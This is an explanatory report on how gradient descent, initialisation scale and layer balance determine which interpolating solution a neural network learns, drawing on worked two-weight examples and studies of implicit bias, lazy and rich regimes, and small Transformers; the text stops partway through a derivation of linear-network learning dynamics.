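# How the training algorithm and the starting weights shape what a small neural network learns

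## What remains undecided once the network and the training data are fixed?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, combines it with the weights through several layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a label. Different weights generally give a different function. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples with known answers. The aim is a function that also gives right answers on other inputs. A network usually has enough weights to fit the examples with many different functions, which give different outputs on other inputs. This report explains how the details of training determine which of these functions the network learns.

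Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of such a system: the architecture (the layout of the layers), the data, the objective, and the learning rule, which includes the starting weights. The objective is a training loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers and zero, or close to it, when they match. The standard learning rule is gradient descent. At the current weights w, the computer works out the gradient of the loss L, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

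w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size. Computing the gradient over every example is slow, so in practice each step uses a small random set of examples, called a mini-batch, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Practitioners draw the starting weights at random because units that start out identical receive identical updates and stay identical.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples held back from training. Test error estimates the true risk, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define as the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Weights that fit every training example are called an interpolating solution.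 Their training error is zero, so the gap equals their error on new data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that "minimise the training error" is an incomplete instruction. Someone must first choose a model class, which for a neural network is the set of all functions the architecture can express. Several functions in the class may then fit the data equally well. The loss is the same for all of them, so something else must determine which one is selected. An implicit bias is a preference for some interpolating solutions (functions that fit the training data exactly) that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty added to the loss.

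### The learned distribution

S is the training data, and A is the training procedure, which includes everything that turns data into a trained network: starting weights, optimiser, step size, batch size, regularisation (any added pressure towards simpler solutions) and stopping rule. Running A twice on the same S with different random seeds gives two different sets of weights, and perhaps two different functions. The learned distribution P(f | S, A) gives the probability that running A on S produces the function f.

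The randomness in the training procedure A comes from the starting weights and the order of the batches. Once both are fixed, training is deterministic, apart from rounding effects in the hardware and any other random steps in A, such as random distortions of the images. So P(f | S, A) is the share of all draws of starting weights and batch orders from which A, trained on the data S, arrives at the function f. If the architecture and S stay fixed and A changes, any change in this distribution is due to the change in A.

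### A model with two weights

A model with no hidden layers, f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂, can be trained on a single example with input (2, 1) and answer 2. It fits the example exactly if 2a + b = 2. This is one equation in two unknowns, so the solutions form a line in the (a, b) plane.

Let e = 2a + b − 2 be the error and ½e² the loss. The gradient is then e·(2, 1), so every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (2, 1). If the weights start at (0, 0), the error is −2, and the first step with step size 0.1 moves them to (0.4, 0.2), where the error is −1. The next two steps move them to (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.35). The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (0.8, 0.4). If the weights start at (0, 2), the prediction is already 2, so the error and gradient are zero and the weights never change.

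Both runs end with a perfect fit to the same data. On the new input (0, 1) they predict 0.4 and 2.

For any starting weights, each step changes a by twice as much as it changes b, so c = a − 2b keeps its starting value. The data determine 2a + b and the starting weights determine a − 2b, so a = (4 + c)/5 and b = (2 − 2c)/5. Suppose the procedure draws both starting weights independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then c has variance 5, and the prediction on (0, 1), which is just b, follows a bell curve with mean 0.4 and standard deviation of about 0.89. This fully describes the learned distribution, since batch order has no effect when there is only one example. Changing the initialisation scale, the typical size of the starting weights, would change the spread in proportion.

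The point (0.8, 0.4) is the closest on the line to the origin. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that on a linear problem with more unknowns than equations, if gradient descent starts from zero and reaches a fit, then in the limit of tiny steps that fit is the one with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). This implicit bias helps only when it suits the problem, so 0.4 need not be the right answer on (0, 1). If the true rule is y = 2x₂, the run that never moved is exactly right and the run from zero is wrong. If the true rule is y = x₁, the right answer is 0, and the run from zero comes closer.

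### Learned distributions of real networks

For a network with hidden layers, researchers usually cannot write down a formula for P(f | S, A), so they sample it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) drew random starting weights, trained the network until the first epoch (a full pass through the data) with no training errors, and recorded the result. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times, discarding runs that never reached a perfect fit. They wanted to compare the sampled distribution with a Bayesian posterior. To compute that posterior, one takes the prior over functions (the probabilities of the functions that random weights compute before training), discards every function that makes a mistake on S, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

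The procedure needs a way to decide when two networks have learned the same function. Mingard and colleagues used tasks with two classes and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same label to every input in a fixed test set. With 100 test inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways to label them, so counting works only because a few functions turn up repeatedly. The estimate also depends on the chosen inputs, because two networks that agree on all of them may differ on others.

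Networks that agree on inputs like their training data can disagree on other inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind language models) to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in the training data. On strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting fails, the networks fell into separate clusters. Some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few one-layer networks used only the first symbol.

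Li and colleagues varied the depth, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the 270 runs differ in architecture and training procedure. Each of the 18 configurations has only 15 runs, from five draws of starting weights and three data orders. But some of the split is due to the seed alone, since networks with two or three layers could learn either rule depending on the settings and the seed.

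In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 six-layer Transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the data order. The final losses were within 5% of one another. They then trained each network further on a new task, using only groups of cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on groups that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 0.30.

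Yang and Park paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data order from each of the same ten. A run's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other starting weights, so a good score depended on a chance combination of the two. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study of language models with 300 million weights, provides similar evidence for ordinary loss. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. With five models per condition, the ranking of these figures means little, but varying either source alone produced nearly the whole spread.

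### Why the model class does not settle the matter

Classical learning theory explains good performance on new data by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low enough relative to the amount of data, every member has a small generalisation gap, so when several fit the training data equally well, it hardly matters which one training selects.

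In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether real networks can fit random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained a small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, without weight decay or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test set. A plainer network with three hidden layers of 512 units also fit both sets of labels perfectly, and its test accuracy was 10.48% with random labels and 52.39% with true ones. The researchers did not retune anything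 for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

This makes the usual capacity measures uninformative. Rademacher complexity, for instance, is the average over random ±1 labellings of the best agreement that any function in the class achieves with them. A class that fits every random labelling scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound on the gap is trivial. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. A large enough class therefore contains functions that fit the true training labels but do very badly on the test set. Training on both sets together, with random labels on the test images, produces such a function.

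One might answer that SGD only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment blocks that reply too: the same procedure did reach the fits to random labels, so the reachable part is not small either. Explicit regularisation does not fill the hole. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain on top of something already working. (On the larger ImageNet collection the contribution was bigger. Removing all regularisers cost 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%, where guessing gives 0.1%.)

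The random-label experiment shows that knowing which functions a network can express is not enough to explain why it learns one that generalises. It does not show that the optimiser is the reason, because the architecture might make functions that generalise far more common among the possible weights than functions that don't.

Two years earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had drawn the bolder conclusion. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of increasing width. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more units, although the classical view predicts that it should rise once extra units can no longer improve the fit. The same happened when they made 5% of the labels random. The results were also almost identical when they replaced SGD with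 a method that uses all the data at every step, which is evidence against mini-batch noise as the cause.

They proposed as an explanation that optimisation steers towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm, and that wider networks offer solutions of even lower complexity. This inference relies on their remark that the vast majority of perfect fits in a large network "would horribly overfit". They did not measure this, and *Deep lifts* (2026) cites later proofs that randomly sampled networks which fit noiseless data can generalise as well.

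A low norm also does not reliably indicate that a solution will generalise well. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a linear method that picks the minimum-norm solution and got 1.2% test error. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a theoretical difficulty: they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation in the way that the classical theorems link the capacity of a class of functions to it.

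### Starting from weights fitted to random labels

If SGD strongly favours simple solutions, it should recover from a bad start. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, constructed starting weights that were designed to be bad. They made several copies of every training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, gave each copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised them all. They then trained from those weights on the original images with their true labels. They did this for four image architectures on four datasets, with five seeds each.

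With plain SGD, the networks fitted the true labels perfectly whether they started from random weights or from weights fitted to random labels. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18, a common image network, reached 84.8% test accuracy from random weights and 56.0% from the weights fitted to random labels. The largest drops were about 40 percentage points, on the harder CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues then added the usual training aids, one at a time and together: data augmentation, weight decay, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

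| Training on the true labels (ResNet18, CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every cell. Any one of the three aids removes most of the damage, and using all three removes all of it.

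The distances the weights travelled suggest why. Relative to the size of the final weights, plain SGD moved ResNet18 by 0.95 from a random start but by only 0.21 from the bad one. From the bad start, it stopped at a perfect fit to the true labels close to the memorising weights, so most of what the network had memorised remained. The two-weight model at (0, 2) is the extreme case, with a distance of zero.

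The training procedure can move test accuracy by almost 29 points with the architecture, the data and the training accuracy all unchanged. This doesn't show how much the procedure matters in ordinary use, since nobody starts from such weights on purpose. Across the five ordinary random starts, the test accuracy of ResNet18 varied by only about 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues also used only standard step-size schedules, and granted that a few enormous steps might have freed the network from the effect of its starting weights. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels before training on fresh images helped under some settings and hurt under others. The paper traces the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

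### Entropy and mutual information

Test accuracy shows whether a procedure ended somewhere good. To ask how much the procedure or the seed decided, researchers have turned to two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity X is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. With natural logarithms in place of log₂, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

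Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and announces the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. A listener's uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the announcement. After hearing "heads", the listener should give heads a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the coin and the announcement is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the announcer were always right, and 0 if the announcer ignored the coin.

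We can replace the coin with the function that a network ends up computing, and the announcement with the random seed or the training data. The entropy of the learned distribution then measures how much a training procedure leaves undecided for given data. It measures only how spread out the distribution is. In the two-weight model, a procedure that always starts at (0, 0) and one that always starts at (0, 2) both have an entropy of zero, although the first predicts 0.4 on the new input and the second predicts 2.

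## How do the starting weights decide which solution gradient descent reaches?

The two runs of the two-weight model ended at (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2), each the point on the line 2a + b = 2 closest to where that run began. In every linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent likewise reaches the solution closest to its starting weights.

### Linear models end at the nearest fit

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y the list of answers, and L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖² the loss. The gradient is

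∇L(w) = Xᵀ(Xw − y)

This is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. So every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of training inputs, and so is the whole displacement from the starting weights w₀ to the final weights w∞.

Now take any other interpolating solution v. Since Xv and Xw∞ both equal y, X(v − w∞) = 0, which means that v − w∞ is at right angles to every training input. It is therefore at right angles to the displacement w∞ − w₀, and Pythagoras gives

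‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖²

So v is further from the starting weights than w∞ is. Gradient descent reaches a fit if no training input is a linear combination of the others and the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. In the two-weight model, XXᵀ is the number 5, so a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 at each step, which is the halving seen earlier.

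In a linear model, training doesn't change any part of w₀ that is at right angles to all the training inputs, because each step is a weighted sum of those inputs, even with mini-batches. Multiplying the starting weights by ten multiplies this part by ten, so the initialisation scale only affects how far the final weights lie from the smallest-norm fit. In neural networks, which multiply weights together, the scale can change what kind of solution gradient descent reaches.

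### A network whose preference depends on the initialisation scale

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out exactly for a diagonal linear network. Its prediction is Σ βᵢxᵢ, as in a linear model, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The squares appear because each input passes through its own hidden unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal. The network can express exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model. All the weights u and v start at the same value α, so every βᵢ starts at 0 whatever α is. Two runs with different α therefore have the same data, architecture and starting function.

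Consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. Let rₙ be the error on example n, and let gᵢ = Σₙ rₙxₙᵢ, the slope of the loss in βᵢ. By the chain rule,

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ  and  dvᵢ/dt = +2gᵢvᵢ

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials:

uᵢ = α exp(−2∫gᵢ dt)  and  vᵢ = α exp(+2∫gᵢ dt)

Squaring and subtracting gives a hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. If νₙ stands for −4∫rₙ dt, the accumulated error on example n, then

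βᵢ = 2α² sinh(Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ)

Nobody needs to calculate the νₙ. Inverting the formula gives

arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ

and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of training inputs. That is also the condition for a minimum under constraints: where a smooth function Q is smallest among the interpolating solutions, its gradient must be a weighted sum of the training inputs. So if gradient flow reaches a fit, that fit minimises the function Q whose slope in βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). Integrating the slope gives the regulariser, a quantity that training minimises among the fits although nobody added it to the loss:

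Q(β) = Σᵢ [ βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) − √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α² ]

The slope rises steadily with βᵢ, so Q is bowl-shaped and has a single minimum among the fits.

When α is large, βᵢ/2α² is small, and arcsinh(z) is close to z for small z. Q is then about Σβᵢ²/4α², which is the squared Euclidean norm up to a constant. When α is small, the slope is about ln(|βᵢ|/α²) in size for any coefficient that is not tiny. The term ln(1/α²) dominates, so the slope is nearly the same size for all such coefficients, and Q is roughly proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, the ℓ₁ norm. Squaring makes one large coefficient add more to the Euclidean norm than several small ones with the same total, so minimizing that norm favours spreading the solution over many coefficients. The ℓ₁ norm grows at the same rate whichever coefficient grows, so minimizing it favours using the coefficients that have the most effect and leaving the others at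 zero.

For the single example with input (2, 1) and answer 2, the formula becomes a = 2α² sinh(2ν) and b = 2α² sinh(ν), where ν is the value that makes 2a + b = 2.

| Starting size α | a | b | ℓ₁ norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.197 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.048 | 0.957 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

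The exponentials explain the last row. The first input is twice as large as the second, so u₁ grows at twice the exponential rate of u₂. By the time the model fits the example, u₁² has grown by a factor of about 9,950 and u₂² by a factor of about 100. With α = 10, both coefficients need only a tiny relative change in the weights, so the exponentials stay nearly linear.

Woodworth and colleagues found that gradient flow here does not end at the weights nearest its start, unlike in a linear model. The proof above fails because the directions in which the weights can move now depend on the weights themselves. Minimising the distance would give the same two extremes as minimising Q, but a different transition between them. The distance criterion approaches the ℓ₁ norm at moderately small α, while Q can require an exponentially small α.

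### When each preference helps

On the new input (0, 1), the network started at α = 0.01 predicts 0.010 and the one started at α = 10 predicts 0.400. If the true rule is y = x₁, the right answer is 0, so the small start is closer. If the rule is y = 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, the right answer is 0.4, so the large start is right and the small start is off by 0.39. If the rule is y = 2x₂, the right answer is 2, so both are badly wrong and the small start is worse. This last rule is as sparse as y = x₁ (both have one non-zero coefficient), but its ℓ₁ norm is twice as large.

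With more inputs and examples, the ℓ₁ preference becomes more reliable for sparse rules. Woodworth and colleagues considered inputs drawn from a bell curve and a true rule that uses only r of d inputs. The fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm generalises well with on the order of r log d examples, while the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm needs on the order of d. Between those two sample sizes, gradient descent fits the training data perfectly from either small or large starting weights, but it learns the rule only from small ones.

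The advantage can reverse when the true rule is not sparse. Suppose its coefficients are drawn independently from one bell curve centred on zero. The smallest-norm fit is then the average of all the rules that agree with the data, weighted by probability, so no other guess has a lower expected squared error. It can still be a poor guess, recovering on average only half of the true rule's squared length when the inputs also follow a bell curve and there are half as many examples as coefficients.

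Small starting weights also slow training, because the gradient is zero at u = v = 0 and a network that starts very close to that point takes a long time to leave it. Woodworth and colleagues found that with a few more examples than the minimum, a much larger α also worked, and they suggested using the largest α that still generalises. With three or more layers instead of two, α no longer has to be exponentially small to approximate the ℓ₁ solution.

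The scale α also affects how much the random seed matters. Suppose the weights behind b start twice as large as those behind a. For large α, Q becomes proportional to a² + b²/4, and the network ends near (0.5, 1) instead of near (0.8, 0.4). With α = 0.01, the same change only moves the solution from (0.995, 0.010) to about (0.980, 0.040). In the limit of small α, the relative sizes of the starting weights no longer affect the solution. Seeds that differ in this way then all lead to the same function, so the learned distribution is a single point.

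### Lazy and rich regimes

The two ends of the table are examples of two regimes that also occur in non-linear networks. For weights w close to the starting weights w₀, the output of any smooth network is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This is a linear model in w, with ∇f(w₀, x) as its fixed list of features. In the lazy regime the weights move so little that the approximation stays accurate throughout training. The minimum-distance proof then applies, with ∇f(w₀, x) in place of x. In the rich regime the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change.

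Researchers track the features through the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the understanding of laziness changed. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues showed that this kernel stops depending on the random starting weights as the network's width goes to infinity, and that training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. This suggested that laziness was a property of very wide networks. Chizat and colleagues then showed that a network of any width becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

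Larger weights need to move by a smaller fraction of their size to change the output by a given amount. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^D, as in a network with D layers of weights, no bias terms and rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). The gradient of the output with respect to the weights then grows as α^(D−1), so the weights need to move by roughly 1/α^(D−1), which is 1/α^D as a fraction of their size. In the diagonal network, the weights that produce a = 0.8 move by 0.2% when α = 10, whereas u₁ grows a hundredfold when α = 0.01.

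Width matters because it changes how easily the output moves. Take k hidden units in parallel, each multiplying an incoming and an outgoing weight of typical size α. Their contributions to the starting output have random signs and largely cancel, so the output is of order α²√k. But the speed at which training changes the output depends on the sum of the squared weights, where nothing cancels, and that is of order α²k. Woodworth and colleagues proved, for a class of such models, that α²k decides the regime as k goes to infinity. If it grows without limit, the network is lazy, even if the starting output shrinks to zero. If α shrinks fast enough for α²k to vanish, an infinitely wide network is still rich. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) gives the rule compactly: a width of k has the same effect as multiplying the initialisation scale by √k. (In classification, sufficiently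 long training reaches the rich solution from any starting scale.)

Woodworth and colleagues saw the switch in a test that theorem doesn't cover. They generated a 10 × 10 table of numbers in which every row is a multiple of the same row, and trained a two-layer model to reproduce 60 of the 100 entries. When α²k was well below 1, the model also predicted the other 40 entries correctly, but when α²k was well above 1, its predictions for them stayed at their starting values. The change happened at about α²k = 1 across the widths they tried.

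They also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying the standard starting weights by α and tuning the step size for each value. Every network fitted all the training images, but test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, which kept the hidden features fixed, gave 2.7%, so the large-α networks gained little from training the hidden layer. The standard setting, α = 1, lies just on the rich side of the transition.

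### Layers of unequal size

So far the layers have started at similar sizes. Consider the simplest two-layer network, f(x) = a(w·x), with a single hidden unit, an outgoing weight a and a vector w of incoming weights. If g is the slope of the loss in the product aw, gradient flow gives da/dt = −w·g and dw/dt = −ag. Then a² and ‖w‖² both change at the rate −2a(w·g), and their difference

δ = a² − ‖w‖²

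keeps its starting value throughout training. Each layer learns at a speed set by the size of the other. Kunin and colleagues solved this model exactly and found that δ, as well as the overall scale, controls the regime.

If the outgoing weight a starts much larger than w, it barely changes, and f is linear in the weights that do move. Training is then lazy, even if the product aw starts very small. If w starts much larger than a, a quickly fits what it can along w's initial direction, and w turns only slowly towards the right one. Kunin and colleagues conclude that learning in linear networks is both rich and fast only when the layers start balanced. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) gives the matching rule for diagonal networks. The regime depends on α/(1 − s²), where s measures the imbalance, from 0 for equal layers to 1 or −1 when one layer dominates. At α = 0.01 and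 s = 0.9999, this ratio is about 50, so the network is lazy despite its small weights.

Non-linear networks behave differently. When a ReLU network starts with large output weights and small first-layer weights, small movements are enough to turn the first-layer weights in new directions and so change which inputs activate each unit. Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network on data generated by a narrow one, keeping the overall scale of the weights small. The wide network's first-layer weights lined up with the narrow network's when the output weights started larger, but not at all when the first-layer weights started larger. In a version with 100 inputs, test loss was lowest when the overall scale was small and the output weights started larger. Starting with larger output weights also reduced the number of examples needed to learn data with a hierarchical structure, and made networks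 trained on modular arithmetic begin to generalise sooner.

### Two ways to draw a curve through points

The output of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is a curve made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) showed how the starting weights determine which curve the trained network fits through a set of data points.

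If the first layer starts much larger than the output layer, the kinks stay put and training only adjusts how sharply the curve bends at each one. Among the possible fits, it finds the one with the smallest sum of squared output weights. In a very wide network this amounts to minimising

∫ f″(x)²/ν(x) dx

where f″ is the curvature and ν(x) describes how densely the starting kinks cover the point x. Because the curvature is squared, many gentle bends cost less than one sharp bend, so the result is smooth. If the draw of the starting weights spreads the kinks evenly, it is exactly a cubic spline, the smooth curve that draughtsmen used to draw with a flexible strip. Starting weights drawn from a bell curve give a smooth curve that is not exactly a cubic spline.

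If the output layer's weights start much larger, the kinks move. Williams and colleagues showed that the kinks gather at data points where the current error is large and opposite in sign to the errors nearby. The network then tends towards a linear spline, which joins the data points with straight lines.

At x = 0.5, the linear spline through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) has a value of 0.5, while the cubic spline with no curvature at its ends has a value of 0.69. Which is better depends on the curve that produced the points, and Williams and colleagues saw no general advantage for either in one dimension.

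The overall scale of the starting weights has a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks of 10,000 units and got linear splines from small starting weights and curves resembling cubic splines from large ones. Changing the relative size of the layers altered the smooth curves but not the linear splines. This is compatible with the finding that imbalance can make a small-scale network lazy, because they fixed the ratio between the layers and shrank both together, so the conserved difference δ shrank too. In the lazy networks with small outputs, one layer stays large while the other shrinks.

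### Which examples a single unit learns

The starting weights can also determine which examples a network learns at all. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), Lai, Wang and colleagues analysed a single unit, f(x) = max(0, w·x). An example contributes to the gradient only while it is active (w·x is positive). Once the set of active examples stops changing, training is ordinary linear regression on that set. By the minimum-distance argument, the weights then move to the nearest point that fits the active examples.

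Suppose a unit is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the answer 1. If the weights start at w = (0.1, 0.1), the unit is active on both inputs and learns both. If they start at (0.1, −0.1), it is active only on the first. The first weight rises to 1, but the second stays at −0.1, so the unit continues to output 0 on the second input. If they start at (−0.1, 0.1), it learns only the second.

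Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles to each other, so an update for one example also shifts the outputs on others and could activate an inactive one. Lai and colleagues proved that this interference is weak when inputs have very many dimensions. If every example starts slightly active, the unit almost certainly learns to fit all the examples with positive answers and to output zero on those with negative answers. They did not prove a general result for random starts, where some examples begin inactive. In their simulations, examples with positive answers that started inactive stayed inactive, and they proved for a small constructed case that this traps the unit in a poor solution. A wide network is less likely to get trapped this way, because each example probably starts active for at least one unit.

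However, many units can end up doing the same thing. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training* (2022), trained a network of 50 hidden units from very small weights, using the smooth tanh in place of the ReLU. Early in training, all the units' incoming weights aligned along a single line. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so gradient descent moves every unit's incoming weights along the same vector, and only the size and sign of the change differ. The network then acts like one with very few units, which helps to explain why small starting weights favour simple functions. Such networks often grow more complex as training continues.

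### Small Transformers

Similar effects appear in Transformers. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a task where the training data do not determine one of the answers. Each training sequence contains a number x followed by two symbols, among irrelevant numbers. Symbol 1 means add 5, symbol 2 means add 1, symbol 3 means subtract 2 and symbol 4 means subtract 8. For 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, the right answer comes from applying both operations to x. For the pair (3, 4), the researchers set the answer to x − 6 instead of x − 10. They left the pair (4, 3) out of the training data and tested it after training.

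For the pair (4, 3), a network could answer x − 10 by composing the two operations, or x − 6 by treating the pair like its mirror image, and both answers are consistent with all the training data. With small starting weights, the networks composed the operations. With larger ones, they copied the exceptional pair and answered x − 6. With very large ones, the deeper networks failed even on new numbers with pairs they had seen. For each seed, the researchers trained with nine step sizes and kept the best score for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. The results are therefore better evidence of which answer a given scale of starting weights can produce than of how often a typical run would produce it. GPT-2, a larger Transformer, showed the same trend.

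The two-layer networks reached the two answers through different mechanisms. In networks that composed the operations, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer merged the results. Networks that copied merged the two symbols in the first layer, which erased their order, and then combined the result with the number. Composing requires four operations, while copying requires ten unordered pairs of symbols. Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks with small starting weights find the four-operation solution first because they have to build up their complexity during training. They also report that small starting weights improved results on three existing tests of language and reasoning, but they increased weight decay at the same time, so the smaller weights may not explain all of the improvement.

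Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, proposed a more specific mechanism. They trained a small Transformer on a mix of addition problems and arbitrary pairings that it could only memorise. When its starting weights were large, it learned both kinds at the same rate and did not generalise to new combinations of the addition symbols. When they were small, it learned the additions first and did generalise. If the weights are tiny, the vector that represents a symbol initially moves in a direction set by the average of the answers that occur with that symbol. Different addition symbols shift the answers by different amounts, so their vectors soon separate. The answers to the arbitrary pairings are random, so their average is about the same for every symbol. The vectors for those symbols therefore stay close together, and the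 network can't distinguish the symbols.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, tested whether small starting weights help in ordinary language modelling. They drew each layer's weights with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer, and compared the usual γ = 0.5 with γ = 1, which makes the starting weights much smaller. The smaller weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

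Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking gain to two parts of the architecture. The normalisation step divides each layer's signal by the signal's size plus a small constant. When the weights are tiny, the constant dominates and the signal no longer reaches its normal size. The attention layers also tended to direct too much attention to the first word, and small starting weights made this worse. After they reduced the constant and added a gate to the attention layers, the gain persisted in the larger models. The 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 25.0% on eight benchmarks with small starting weights and 22.5% with the usual ones. Raising γ above 1 made the loss worse, because each layer then starts by adding almost nothing to the signal passing through it.

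## In what order do small networks learn, and can the order keep them from a solution?

A network with hidden layers that starts from small weights tends to learn in stages, with long pauses between them. The order matters because training ends once the network fits the data, so a network that does so at an early stage never reaches the later ones. It also matters because some stages take so long that, in practice, the network never finishes them.

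### The learning curve of a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a simple case exactly. Their network has one hidden layer and no non-linearity, so its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength s.

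If the starting weights line up with these components, each component grows independently, as if it had its own tiny network with one weight a into the hidden layer and one weight b out of it. The loss for that component is ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

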